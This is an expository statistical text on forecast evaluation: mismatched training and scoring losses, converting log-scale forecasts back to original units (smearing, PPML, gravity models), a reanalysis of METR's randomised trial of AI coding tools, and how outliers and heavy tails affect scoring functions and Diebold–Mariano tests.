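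The team pretrained small neural networks on the records by three different methods and then fitted a linear model to the networks' outputs. They had trained the linear models on squared error but judged them on absolute error in days. After reviewers raised questions, they fitted new linear models to the same outputs, some with squared error and some with a Huber loss whose threshold of 0.01 days makes it almost identical to absolute error. As a benchmark, they used a constant forecast equal to the median stay in the training data. The results for the combined data, in days of mean absolute error, were:

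| Pretraining method | Trained on squared error | Trained on absolute error | Constant median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoding | 2.469 | 2.193 | 2.403 |
| Joint-embedding prediction | 2.506 | 2.215 | 2.403 |
| Contrastive learning | 2.486 | 2.200 | 2.403 |

All the models trained on squared error did worse than the constant median, by 1–5% across the three datasets. These networks had still learned something about length of stay, because they beat a constant forecast of the training mean on squared error. The models trained on absolute error beat the constant median by 7–12%, in all five repeated runs on each dataset.

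The penalty is roughly what the skew implies. In a lognormal distribution whose mean is twice its median, forecasting the mean gives an expected absolute error 17% higher than forecasting the median. A model that forecasts means must therefore use its inputs to cut the absolute error by about a seventh to match a constant forecast of the median. In SLICES, switching the training loss from absolute to squared error raised the absolute error by 12–14%.

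The mismatch also distorted the comparison between pretraining methods. In the original results, contrastive learning had the lowest error and beat the constant, while masked autoencoding did worse than the constant. The team had trained on squared error but used absolute error on validation data to decide when to stop, and the contrastive models came from the first few passes through the training data. Once training and stopping used the same loss, masked autoencoding was best on two of the three datasets, and the methods differed by at most 0.03 days.

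Good inputs can outweigh the mismatch between training with squared error and scoring on absolute error. When Ill and colleagues adjusted the whole network for the task, still with squared error, the models beat the constant median by 8–14% on absolute error. They did not repeat this training with absolute error, so how much the mismatch increased these models' error is unknown.

### When the choice of loss changes little

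Other evidence suggests that fitting a model with one error measure and evaluating it with another rarely matters. In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study, Koutsandreas, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) tested whether this mismatch harms accuracy and whether the ranking of forecasting methods changes with the error measure. They found only small discrepancies between measures, especially between measures of the same type, such as two percentage errors.

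This result is compatible with SLICES, which compared models that forecast means with a constant that forecast the median. Rankings of forecasting methods usually compare methods with similar targets. If all of them report means, absolute error penalises them all for it, and the ranking still depends mainly on how well each method uses its information.

Chan and Pauwels (2023) prove a result of this kind for weighted averages of several forecasts, with weights that sum to one. The best weights are the same under squared and absolute error for a wide class of error distributions, including skewed ones. For example, if the errors of every combination have the same shape and differ only in spread, the combination with the smallest spread is best under both measures. In small samples the estimated weights can still differ, and Chan and Pauwels found those based on absolute error less sensitive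 to outliers.

How errors are scaled can affect the reliability of a ranking more than the choice between squared and absolute error. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, studied a retail sales forecasting competition. They repeatedly split the sales series into two halves, ranked 50 leading entries on each half and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical rankings. Each level of aggregation, from single products to total sales, had equal weight. When they divided the errors by each series' typical past change from one period to the next, the average correlation was 0.70 for both squared and absolute errors. When they divided absolute errors by total actual sales, it was 0.88. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) reports a related effect of scale in an earlier competition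 with 1,001 series, where methods that did well on mean squared error did so entirely because of a small number of series.

For lognormal outcomes, the cost of aiming at the wrong target is easy to calculate. Forecasting the mean instead of the median raises the expected absolute error by:

- 1% when σ = 0.3
- 3% when σ = 0.5
- 12% when σ = 1
- 43% when σ = 2

Here σ is the log standard deviation that remains after the model has used its inputs. If better information makes a method's forecasts 10% more accurate, the method will still be ahead at σ = 0.5 even if it forecasts the wrong average, but it can fall behind at σ = 1.

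The level of detail in the forecasts affects σ. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 25 methods on monthly sales from an online marketplace for technical services. In a typical month the market total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's sales move by 32%. For individual customers, two methods had a lower average scaled squared error than the company's existing method but a significantly higher absolute error pooled over all forecasts. Pooling may also weight customers differently, so squaring may not explain the whole reversal. Of the 24 alternatives, 19 beat the existing method on both measures.

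The risk is greatest when competing methods differ only in their training loss. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) criticises studies that compare methods on absolute error after training the new method on it but the competitors on squared error. At σ = 1, this could give the new method an 11% lower absolute error than a competitor that uses the same information. The scikit-learn guide recommends choosing the target first and then using one strictly consistent loss for both training and evaluation. A fair comparison also requires retraining the competitors with that loss.

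## Turning a log-scale forecast back into original units

Many forecasting models predict the logarithm of an outcome because multiplicative effects become additive on that scale. A budget is in hours or dollars, so the forecaster has to convert the result back. Forecasters usually do this by taking the exponential, which gives the geometric mean.

### What the exponential gives

Let η be the log-scale forecast for a case with inputs z, and let r be the remaining error:

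ln y = η + r, with E[r | z] = 0.

Taking exponentials gives y = e^η × e^r, so the three averages of the outcome for given inputs are:

- geometric mean: e^η
- median: e^η × e^(median of r)
- arithmetic mean: e^η × E[e^r | z]

The forecast e^η is the geometric mean of y because η is the mean of ln y. It is also the median if the error r has a median of zero, as it does when its distribution is symmetric.

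The exponentiated forecast is lower than the arithmetic mean unless r is always zero, because E[e^r | z] is at least 1 by Jensen's inequality. Economists and statisticians call the gap retransformation bias.

Suppose four repair jobs in small buildings took 5, 8, 10 and 25 hours, and four in large buildings took 25, 40, 50 and 125 hours. A regression of the logarithm of hours on building type gives log-scale forecasts of 2.303 and 3.912. Their exponentials are 10 and 50, the geometric means of the two groups. The arithmetic means are 12 and 60, and the medians are 9 and 45. The medians differ from the geometric means because the log errors in each group, −0.69, −0.22, 0 and 0.92, have a mean of zero but a median below zero. If a firm had used the exponentials to forecast these jobs, it would have planned 240 hours for work that took 288.

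### The lognormal correction and Duan's smearing estimate

If the errors r are normally distributed with the same standard deviation for every case, the outcome is lognormal for given inputs and the missing factor is e^(σ²/2). The analyst estimates it in three steps:

1. Square the log errors and add them up. For the eight jobs the total is 2.74.
2. Divide by the number of cases minus the number of fitted coefficients, here 8 − 2 = 6, to get the variance s² = 0.457.
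3. Multiply each exponentiated forecast by e^(s²/2) = 1.26.

The corrected forecasts are 12.6 and 62.8 hours.

In 1983 Duan proposed a correction that does not assume a normal distribution, known as the smearing estimate:

1. Take the exponential of each log error. This gives the ratio of each outcome to its exponentiated forecast. For the repair jobs, the ratios are 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 2.5 in each group.
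2. Average the ratios. The result is 4.8/4 = 1.2.
3. Multiply each exponentiated forecast by this average.

The forecasts are 12 and 60 hours. This is the same as applying every past error to the new case and averaging the results. For example, a new job in a small building could take 10 × 0.5, 10 × 0.8, 10 × 1 or 10 × 2.5 hours, which average 12.

Smearing is the safer choice when the log errors are not normal. For exponential waiting times with a mean of 100, the lognormal correction and Finney's estimator both approach 128 as the sample grows, while the smearing estimate approaches 100. When the errors are normal, the lognormal correction is more precise in large samples.

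A recording error in a single job can distort both factors, and with them every forecast. If a clerk enters the job of 125 hours as 1,250, the smearing factor rises from 1.2 to 2.5. The forecast for small buildings then rises from 12 to 25 hours, although their records are unchanged. The lognormal factor also rises to about 2.5.

### When the spread depends on the inputs

A single correction factor is right only if E[e^r | z] is the same for all inputs. Suppose the jobs in large buildings had instead taken 12.5, 32, 50 and 312.5 hours. Their geometric mean would still be 50, but their log errors would be twice as large as before, and their arithmetic mean would be 101.75.

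| Forecast | Small buildings | Large buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the log-scale forecast | 10 | 50 |
| With the lognormal correction (factor 1.77) | 17.7 | 88.5 |
| With the smearing estimate (factor 1.62) | 16.2 | 80.9 |
| Arithmetic mean of the jobs | 12 | 101.75 |

Both corrections are now too high for small buildings and too low for large ones, because each applies a single factor to all buildings, while small ones need 1.2 and large ones need 2.04.

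Neither correction can fix a comparison between the groups, because multiplying every forecast by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged. Large buildings are still forecast to take five times as long as small ones, but the ratio of the arithmetic means is 8.5.

The analyst can calculate a separate smearing factor for each of two groups, an approach that Manning developed in 1998, but for a continuous input such as floor area, the analyst has to estimate how the factor changes with the input. If the errors are normal with a variance s²(z) that depends on the input z, the arithmetic mean is e^(η + s²(z)/2). The elasticity of the arithmetic mean, its percentage response to a 1% rise in z, then differs from the slope of the log regression. For example, if s² rises by 0.2 for each unit of ln z, the elasticity is 0.1 higher than the slope.

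### The case for Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood

Economists face this problem with the gravity equation, which predicts trade between two countries from the sizes of their economies and the distance between them. For decades they took logarithms and estimated it by least squares. Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2003), in *Gravity-Defying Trade*, argued that this practice can produce seriously wrong results.

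They interpret the gravity equation as a statement about the arithmetic mean of trade:

y = e^η × u, with η = a + bz and E[u | z] = 1.

Taking logarithms gives ln y = a + bz + ln u. Least squares recovers b only if the average of ln u does not change with z. But that average depends on how widely u varies. If u is lognormal with variance v, then

E[ln u] = −½ ln(1 + v).

If v changes with z, the estimated slope reflects that change. For trade data, v is constant only if the variance of trade is exactly proportional to the square of its mean, and Santos Silva and Tenreyro see no reason to expect that.

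If the variance of the outcome y equals its mean m, then u = y/m has variance v = 1/m. When m rises from 1 to 10, ln m rises by 2.30. The average of ln u also rises, from −0.35 to −0.05, because the scatter shrinks relative to the mean. The average of ln y therefore rises by 2.60, so the slope of ln y against ln m is 13% too steep over this range.

Their remedy is to leave the outcome in its original units and fit the curve m = e^(a + bz) by solving

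Σ(y − m) = 0 and Σ(y − m)z = 0,

where the sums run over all observations. These are the conditions for the best fit under the Poisson loss, which needs only the right formula for the mean, as the previous section explained. Gourieroux, Monfort and Trognon first noted this property in 1984, and statisticians call the method Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, or PPML. The outcomes do not have to be counts, and some of them can be zero, which rules out taking logarithms. The standard errors do need adjusting, because the Poisson formula for the variance is usually wrong.

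The first condition makes the fitted values add up to the total of the outcomes, so PPML needs no correction factor. For the repair jobs with unequal spread, PPML gives forecasts of 12 and 101.75 hours.

### Simulations and trade results

Santos Silva and Tenreyro tested three methods on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. Each data set had 1,000 observations, each with mean e^(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ was a normally distributed input and x₂ was a 0/1 input that equalled 1 in 40% of cases. They multiplied each mean by a lognormal error with an average of 1 and generated 10,000 data sets for each of four patterns of variance. They then repeated the tests with outcomes rounded to whole numbers, which turned many small outcomes into zeros. As was common practice, they dropped the zeros before running the log regression.

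The table shows the average error in the coefficient of x₁, whose true value is 1.

| Variance of the outcome at mean m | Log regression | Least squares, log link | PPML | Log regression, rounded data | PPML, rounded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m² | 0.000 | +0.273 | −0.005 | −0.410 | +0.024 |
| m | +0.211 | +0.001 | 0.000 | −0.244 | +0.022 |
| m + m² if x₂ = 0, m + 2.72m² if x₂ = 1 | +0.133 | +0.327 | −0.006 | −0.452 | +0.021 |
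| m³ | −0.289 | +1.664 | −0.036 | −0.496 | −0.003 |

The log regression is accurate only in the first pattern, where the spread on the log scale is constant. It is also the most precise method there, because it is equivalent to maximum likelihood for lognormal data. Its estimated slope is too steep in the second pattern, where the relative scatter shrinks as the mean grows, and too flat in the fourth, where the relative scatter widens. Least squares with a log link is often far off, because a few large, noisy observations dominate the fit. PPML is within 4% of the truth in every pattern.

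Santos Silva and Tenreyro acknowledge that the size of these errors depends on the design of their simulation. They also take the coefficient of the arithmetic mean as the true value, so their results cannot show that the log regression estimates the geometric mean poorly.

They then applied PPML and the log regression to trade among 137 countries in 1990, which gives 18,632 pairs of exporter and importer. Only 52% of the pairs traded. A free-trade agreement was associated with 117% more trade between its members in the log regression and 30% more with PPML. The elasticity of trade with respect to distance was −1.17 in the log regression and −0.79 with PPML. A shared colonial history raised trade by almost 45% in the log regression and had no detectable effect with PPML.

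The zeros did not cause these differences. When Santos Silva and Tenreyro ran PPML on only the 9,637 pairs with positive trade, the same pairs used in the log regression, the estimated effect of a free-trade agreement was still 30%. A test for a wrongly specified curve rejected the log regression but not PPML.

In *The Log of Gravity at 15*, a review of the later literature, Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2021) recall that they first looked beyond the log regression because of zeros, but that Jensen's inequality turned out to matter more. Dropping the zeros barely changes the PPML estimates, because pairs with no trade usually have expected trade close to zero, so their errors are tiny. PPML also performed well in further simulations from 2011 with many zeros and an exponential mean, contrary to some researchers' claims that it performs badly when the data contain many zeros.

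### Two methods with different targets

Santos Silva and Tenreyro concede in a footnote that, for strictly positive outcomes, the log regression consistently estimates the coefficients of the geometric mean. These can differ greatly from those of the arithmetic mean and even have the opposite sign. Munroe and colleagues build their 2026 reply on this point, arguing that direct comparisons of the two methods are flawed because the methods estimate different quantities.

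The log regression assumes that the geometric mean has a constant elasticity, while PPML assumes that the arithmetic mean does. Both assumptions can hold when the errors are independent of the inputs, but in most applications at most one does.

Munroe and colleagues favour the log model when people respond differently to the same change. For example, if two customers with constant price elasticities of −2 and −4 each buy 100 units at $1, they buy 25 and 6.25 units at $2. The elasticity of the geometric mean of their purchases is the plain average of their elasticities, −3, at every price. The elasticity of total sales weights each customer by the amount bought, so it goes from −3 at $1 to −2.4 at $2 and −2.1 at $4 as the more sensitive customer's share of sales falls.

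A seller maximising profit needs the elasticity of total sales. If each unit costs about $1.17 to make, the best price is $2. A seller who uses the log regression's −3 would charge $1.75 and earn about 3% less. PPML gives a single elasticity between −3 and −2.1, which is also not right at every price. Munroe and colleagues therefore conclude that PPML does not consistently estimate the elasticity of the arithmetic mean when elasticities differ between people. PPML's fitted curve can still be a reasonable approximation, as in Santos Silva and Winkelmann's work on curves with the wrong shape.

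Their own estimator uses flexible machine-learning methods to estimate how the average of e^r changes with the inputs, with an adjustment that removes the main bias those methods introduce. It then averages the rate of change of the logarithm of this average over the data and adds the result to the log regression's slope, which gives the average elasticity of the arithmetic mean.

Researchers re-estimated 50 results that five leading economics journals published in 2020. The published estimates were elasticities of the geometric mean. In 19 of the 50, the elasticity of the arithmetic mean was significantly different. Among those 19, the median absolute gap was 65% of the original estimate, and in four the two elasticities had opposite signs.

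The 65% covers only the results with a significant difference, so the typical gap across all 50 is probably smaller. In the other 31, the elasticities for the two means may be similar, or there may be too little data to tell them apart. Still, the choice of average made a statistically detectable difference in more than a third of the results.

The difference between the arithmetic and geometric means matters when economists calculate the value of a tax change. Revenue depends on total income, so they use the elasticity of the arithmetic mean of top incomes. Munroe and colleagues point out that some of these calculations take the elasticity from log regressions, which estimate the response of the geometric mean instead.

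The problem is harder when the input is not randomly assigned. Economists often use an instrument, an outside source of variation that affects the outcome only through the input. With a log regression, standard assumptions about the instrument identify the average elasticity, but not the elasticity of the arithmetic mean, which also depends on whether people with high elasticities have large outcomes and on how widely elasticities vary. Munroe and colleagues add an assumption about how the instrument affects the input, which lets them estimate the arithmetic mean's elasticity. When they applied this method to 19 published results, 13 of the new estimates differed significantly from the originals.

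The disagreement between the models disappears in an experiment with a single yes/no treatment, because PPML fits the two groups' arithmetic means exactly and the log regression fits their geometric means exactly. PPML and a log regression with a separate smearing factor for each group then both give the ratio of arithmetic means. Without the smearing factors, the log regression gives the ratio of geometric means.

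### METR's trial of AI coding tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR that provides a worked example. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take. The researchers then randomly allowed AI tools for 136 of the tasks and forbade them for the other 110. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

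Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as the ratio of the expected completion times with and without it, which is a ratio of arithmetic means. But they estimate it by regressing the logarithm of the time on whether AI was allowed and on the logarithm of the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The exponential of the AI coefficient is a ratio of geometric means. They state that the two ratios are equal if the errors r are independent of the treatment and the forecast. The factor E[e^r] is then the same with and without AI, so it cancels when one arithmetic mean is divided by the other.

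Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced METR's result from its public data and also calculated the ratio of arithmetic means, using PPML to adjust for the forecasts.

| Extra time with AI | Adjusted for the forecasts | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of geometric means | +18.8% | +23.0% |
| Ratio of arithmetic means | +24.0% | +33.7% |

The columns differ because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be longer. Developers had forecast that, without AI, those tasks would take 116 minutes on average and the others 106 minutes. The adjusted figures correct for this imbalance, so they are the better guide.

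Most of the gap between the adjusted figures comes from the spread. The log errors had a standard deviation of 0.66 with AI and 0.60 without it. If the times are lognormal, the arithmetic mean exceeds the geometric mean by e^(0.66²/2) = 1.243 with AI and by e^(0.60²/2) = 1.197 without it. The ratio of arithmetic means is therefore

1.188 × 1.243/1.197 = 1.234,

or about 23% extra time. This accounts for 4.6 of the 5.2 percentage points between 18.8% and 24.0%. The rest may reflect errors that are not exactly lognormal and the different weights that the two methods give to long tasks. Lijo found little evidence that the effect of AI depended on the forecast length of the task.

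Both figures are correct, the 18.8% for the typical proportional change and the 24.0% for the change in total hours. If tasks would take 1,000 hours without AI, the 24.0% implies they would take 1,240 hours with it. Neither figure shows how often AI helped. Developers did each task once, either with AI or without it, so nobody observed the time saved or lost on any single task. Lijo calculates that AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

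The difference between the two estimates is small compared with their uncertainty. Lijo's 95% intervals, which allow for the small number of developers, run from −0.2% to 41.6% for the geometric ratio and from 0.4% to 53.2% for the arithmetic ratio.

When the spreads differ more, one ratio can show an increase while the other shows a decrease. In a hypothetical example from Lijo, a tool slows down short tasks and speeds up long ones. The logarithms of the times have a variance of 1 without the tool and 0.58 with it. The ratio of geometric means is e^0.1, or 10.5% more time, while the ratio of arithmetic means is e^(0.1 + (0.58 − 1)/2) = e^(−0.11), or 10.4% less time. The typical task takes longer, but the total time falls because long tasks make up most of the hours.

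In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In an update, METR (2026) estimates that AI changed completion times by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new recruits (interval −15% to +9%). The update does not give a ratio of arithmetic means. Lijo calculated one for the returning developers, using PPML on METR's public data, and found a change of −25%. Lijo counts nine returning developers rather than METR's ten.

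This time the arithmetic ratio shows the larger saving, 25% compared with 18%. If the times are lognormal, that gap would mean that the variance of the log errors was about 0.18 lower with AI than without it. But the gap is well inside the interval around METR's estimate, and Lijo draws no conclusion from it.

METR considers its new data an unreliable guide to the true effect because of problems that no choice of average can fix. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made their time on each task hard to measure. METR thinks the missing developers and tasks are those that AI helps most, so the true saving is probably larger than either figure.

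### Kennedy's correction

METR's 18.8% is the exponential of an estimated coefficient. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such estimates need a correction even when the target is the geometric mean.

*The Well-meaning Economist* traces the dispute to a 1980 article by Halvorsen and Palmquist about log regressions with yes/no inputs. If such an input has coefficient c, switching the input from no to yes multiplies the geometric mean of the outcome by e^c. Researchers had often read the coefficient as the proportional change. Hanushek and Quigley, for example, took a coefficient of 0.64 to mean that Black college graduates in the United States earned 1.64 times as much as otherwise similar college dropouts. Halvorsen and Palmquist corrected the factor to e^0.64, or about 1.9.

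Kennedy replied in 1981 that e^ĉ, where ĉ is an estimate of c, is too high on average. If ĉ is normally distributed around c with variance V, the average of e^ĉ is e^(c + V/2). Kennedy therefore proposed e^(ĉ − V/2), with V estimated from the data. Giles in 1982 and van Garderen and Shah in 2002 tried to refine the method but in the end endorsed Kennedy's version. International manuals for consumer and producer price indexes now include the correction.

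Kennedy's correction looks similar to the lognormal correction e^(s²/2) but solves a different problem. It lowers the estimate to account for V, the uncertainty in one coefficient, which shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The lognormal correction raises the forecast to account for the scatter of outcomes, s², which more data does not reduce.

In METR's trial, the AI coefficient has a standard error of about 0.08, so V/2 is 0.0032 and Kennedy's correction lowers the estimated slowdown from 18.8% to 18.4%. The correction matters more in small samples. With a standard error of 0.5, it lowers the estimated factor by 12%.

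Gorajek argues that the correction is unnecessary for anyone who wants the geometric mean. Kennedy compares the arithmetic mean of e^ĉ with the true value, but an estimate of the geometric mean should be quasi-unbiased, which here means centred on the true value on the log scale. The uncorrected estimate already is, because the average of ĉ equals c. Kennedy's correction shifts that average to c − V/2 and so introduces a bias on the log scale.

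The argument assumes that the researcher measures errors in the estimated factor the same way as errors in forecasts of the outcome, which need not be so. Suppose an agency pays each claimant a fixed sum times the estimated factor, and wants the average payment to equal the fixed sum times the true factor. The agency then cares about the arithmetic mean of e^ĉ, and Kennedy's correction serves that purpose even though the factor itself is a ratio of geometric means.

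Kennedy's correction does not convert a log-scale estimate into a ratio of arithmetic means. In METR's trial, it moves the estimate from 18.8% to 18.4%, slightly further from the 24.0% figure for total hours.

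## Outliers in the scores that compare forecasts

An extreme outcome can also change the ranking of forecasts that are already fixed. Evaluators rank methods by their average penalty, so a single period can decide the comparison. When the target is the arithmetic mean, no scoring function removes this risk.

### The Bregman family

Savage proved in 1971 that, under mild conditions, every scoring function that is consistent for the arithmetic mean has the form

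S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is a convex function, meaning that its graph bends upwards, and φ′ is its slope. The penalty is the vertical gap at y between the graph of φ and the straight line that touches it at x. With φ(y) = y², the formula gives (x − y)², the squared error.

Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, identified a useful subfamily for positive outcomes. In Gneiting's notation, its members have an index b, and for b other than 0 and 1 the formula is

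S(x, y) = (y^b − x^b)/(b(b − 1)) − x^(b−1)(y − x)/(b − 1).

Its best-known members are:

| b | Scoring function | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half the squared error | (x − y)²/2 |
| 1 | Half the Poisson deviance | y ln(y/x) − y + x |
| 0 | QLIKE (from "quasi-likelihood") | y/x − ln(y/x) − 1 |

The Poisson and gamma losses used to fit models are the second and third of these scores without the terms that depend only on the outcome y.

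Multiplying both x and y by a constant c multiplies the penalty by c^b, so a ranking is the same whether the evaluator measures costs in dollars or cents. Patton proves that no other Bregman functions for positive quantities scale this way, and that other members of the wider family can reverse a ranking when the units change. Apart from constant factors, squared error is the only Bregman function that depends only on the difference between forecast and outcome, and QLIKE is the only one that depends only on their ratio.

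The next table gives the penalties for a forecast of 1 when the outcome is 0.1, 10 or 100.

| Scoring function | y = 0.1 | y = 10 | y = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.81 | 81 | 9,801 |
| Half the Poisson deviance | 0.67 | 14.0 | 361.5 |
| QLIKE | 1.40 | 6.70 | 94.4 |
| Absolute error | 0.90 | 9.0 | 99.0 |
| Squared log ratio | 5.30 | 5.30 | 21.2 |

A ranking of two forecasts depends on the difference between their penalties for the same outcome. As the outcome grows, that difference can grow without limit under QLIKE but not under absolute error, even though the penalties themselves look about equally sensitive to a very large outcome.

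### The difference between two scores

Suppose two forecasters predict the same outcome y, one with x₁ and the other with a higher number, x₂. Under a Bregman function, the term φ(y) appears in both penalties and cancels:

S(x₁, y) − S(x₂, y) = [φ′(x₂) − φ′(x₁)] y + a term that depends only on the forecasts.

The slope of a convex function rises, so the coefficient of y is positive. As the outcome grows, the difference moves in favour of the higher forecast at a constant rate and without limit. For the main scoring functions, the differences are:

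| Scoring function | Penalty of x₁ minus penalty of x₂ |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 2(x₂ − x₁)y − (x₂² − x₁²) |
| Half the Poisson deviance | ln(x₂/x₁) y − (x₂ − x₁) |
| QLIKE | (1/x₁ − 1/x₂) y − ln(x₂/x₁) |
| Squared log ratio | 2 ln(x₂/x₁) × [ln y − ½(ln x₁ + ln x₂)] |
| Absolute error | between −(x₂ − x₁) and x₂ − x₁ |

For the squared log ratio, the difference between the two forecasts' scores is linear in ln y, so it also grows without limit, but slowly. For absolute error, the difference stops changing once the outcome is above both forecasts. The higher forecast's advantage is then x₂ − x₁, whether the outcome is 10 or 10,000 units above them.

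If one forecaster always forecasts x₁ and another always forecasts x₂, the average difference between their scores under a Bregman function depends on the outcomes only through their arithmetic mean. The higher forecast scores better when that mean exceeds a threshold between x₁ and x₂, which for squared error is the midpoint. A single large enough outcome can raise the mean above the threshold, and so reverse the ranking, under every strictly consistent Bregman function.

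By Savage's theorem, one outcome can overturn the ranking of forecasts under any score that targets the mean, so an evaluator who wants to prevent this has to choose another target.

### A reversal in the example sample

Suppose one forecaster predicts 150 for every value in the example sample and another predicts 1,000. The arithmetic mean is 151.7, so 150 is nearly right. The clerk then enters 500 as 50,000, and the mean becomes 5,652. The table gives the average penalty for 150 minus the average penalty for 1,000, so a negative number means that 150 has the lower penalty.

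| Scoring function | Correct sample | 500 entered as 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −719,667 | +8,630,333 |
| Half the Poisson deviance | −562 | +9,872 |
| QLIKE | −1.04 | +30.1 |
| Absolute error | −739 | −628 |
| Squared log ratio | −5.14 | −3.20 |

The error reverses the ranking under all three Bregman functions and under neither of the others.

With the other eight values correct, the last entry reverses the ranking if it exceeds 2,148 under QLIKE, 3,167 under the Poisson deviance or 4,310 under squared error. QLIKE penalises forecasts that are too low more heavily than forecasts that are too high by the same amount, so it switches to the higher forecast sooner. Under the squared log ratio, the entry would have to exceed about 98 million. No single entry can reverse the ranking under absolute error, because the ninth value can add at most 850 more to the total error of the 150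 forecast than to that of the 1,000 forecast, while the other eight add 6,500 more to the total error of the 1,000 forecast.

The reversal is a mistake if 50,000 is a typing error, but correct if it is a real cost and the evaluator cares about the total. A budget of 150 for each of the nine projects would then fall short by 49,515, and a budget of 1,000 each by 41,865.

### Which periods count most

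When forecasts vary from period to period, the losses in Patton's family differ in how they weight the periods, as they do when used to fit a model. Squared error gives the most extra weight to periods with high forecasts, the Poisson deviance gives less, and QLIKE gives none.

The choice of score can change the ranking of two methods even without an outlier. Suppose sales are 100 in each of ten quiet months and 1,000 in one busy month. Method A forecasts the quiet months perfectly but predicts 500 for the busy one. Method B forecasts the busy month perfectly but predicts 200 for each quiet one. Method B has the lower total squared error (100,000 compared with 250,000), but Method A has the lower total under the Poisson formula (193 compared with 307) and under QLIKE (0.31 compared with 1.93).

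The same weights determine how much each outlier affects the comparison. Take forecasts of 1 and 2 for a quiet period in which the outcome is 100, and forecasts of 100 and 200 for a busy period in which the outcome is 1,000. Under squared error, the higher forecast beats the lower one by 197 in the quiet period and by 170,000 in the busy one. Under QLIKE, it wins by 49.3 in the quiet period and by 4.3 in the busy one. Switching from squared error to QLIKE therefore makes the comparison less sensitive to extreme outcomes when the forecasts were already high, and more sensitive to them when the forecasts were low.

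*Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) describes a related trade-off, in which QLIKE is less sensitive than squared error to forecasts that are far too high but more sensitive to forecasts that are far too low. The QLIKE penalty is 3.6 for a forecast 100 times the outcome and 94.4 for a forecast one hundredth of the outcome.

### Significance tests under heavy tails

Evaluators often test whether a difference in average scores could be due to chance. The usual test, which Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995, uses the score difference in each period, d = S(x₁, y) − S(x₂, y). The test statistic is the average of d divided by the estimated standard error of that average. At the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that one forecasting method is better if the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The standard error has to allow for correlation between periods, because forecasts made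 several steps ahead are affected by some of the same surprises. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (2026) uses this test to compare forecasting methods on squared error and QLIKE.

*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) lists the test's assumptions. The series d of score differences must be stable over time and only weakly correlated across distant periods, and its average must follow a central limit theorem with a finite variance. Heavy-tailed outcomes can violate the last condition. With fixed forecasts and a Bregman function, d is a linear function of the outcome y, so it has infinite variance whenever y does.

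For example, suppose the outcomes follow the Pareto distribution with tail exponent 1.2, whose arithmetic mean is 6.0, and one forecaster always predicts 4 while another always predicts 8. Under squared error, the penalty for 4 minus the penalty for 8 is d = 8(y − 6), which has an expected value of zero, so the forecasts are equally good. But 88% of outcomes are below 6, and for those the forecast of 4 has the lower penalty. Most samples contain too few huge outcomes to offset this. Their sample variance is also too small, so the misleading average of d looks precise.

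Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) derive the statistic's large-sample distribution in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*. When the variance is infinite, this distribution is not normal and may not be centred on zero. For independent differences whose extremes are all positive, as in the example, their formula gives an average statistic of −0.8 at a tail exponent of 1.5 and −2.7 at 1.2. The second average is beyond the 1.96 threshold, so the evaluator will often declare the lower forecast significantly better when the two are equally good. In their simulations, a test that should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time rejected it up to 70% of the time, whatever the sample size.

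Absolute error avoids the problem when the forecasts are fixed, because the gap between them bounds the size of d. When the forecasts react to extreme outcomes, that gap can be heavy-tailed too, and the problem can return. Such forecasts cause more trouble under squared error. If one method repeats the last outcome, d contains the square of that outcome, and squaring halves the tail exponent. Outcomes with a tail exponent of 3 have a finite variance, but d then has an exponent of 1.5 and an infinite variance.

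Frederiksen and colleagues recommend taking the critical values from the data instead of the normal distribution:

1. Calculate the statistic for the whole series of n differences, as their sum divided by the square root of the sum of their squares.
2. Calculate the same statistic for every run of 1.5√n consecutive differences, rounded down. With 1,000 differences, this gives 954 overlapping runs of 47.
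3. Conclude that one method is better only if the full-sample statistic lies outside the range that contains the middle 95% of the values from the runs.

The method works because the short runs have the same skew as the full series. As the sample grows, the method's error rate approaches 5% whether or not the variance is finite, but the expected difference must be finite. If it is infinite or undefined, even a large sample may not reveal a difference. A modified statistic has been proposed for such cases.

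The choice of test changed the conclusion in a comparison of forecasts of extreme losses on emerging-market exchange rates. Under the standard test, a GARCH model, which updates its variance estimate after each day's return, was significantly better than all nine rivals. With critical values from the runs, none of the more sophisticated models was significantly better than simple forecasts based on a rolling window of past data.

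### Noisy measurements of volatility

The linearity that exposes Bregman functions to outliers also lets an evaluator who cannot observe the quantity of interest rank forecasts using a noisy measurement of it, provided the measurement is right on average. Because d is linear in y, replacing the true value with the measurement leaves the expected difference, and so the expected ranking, unchanged.

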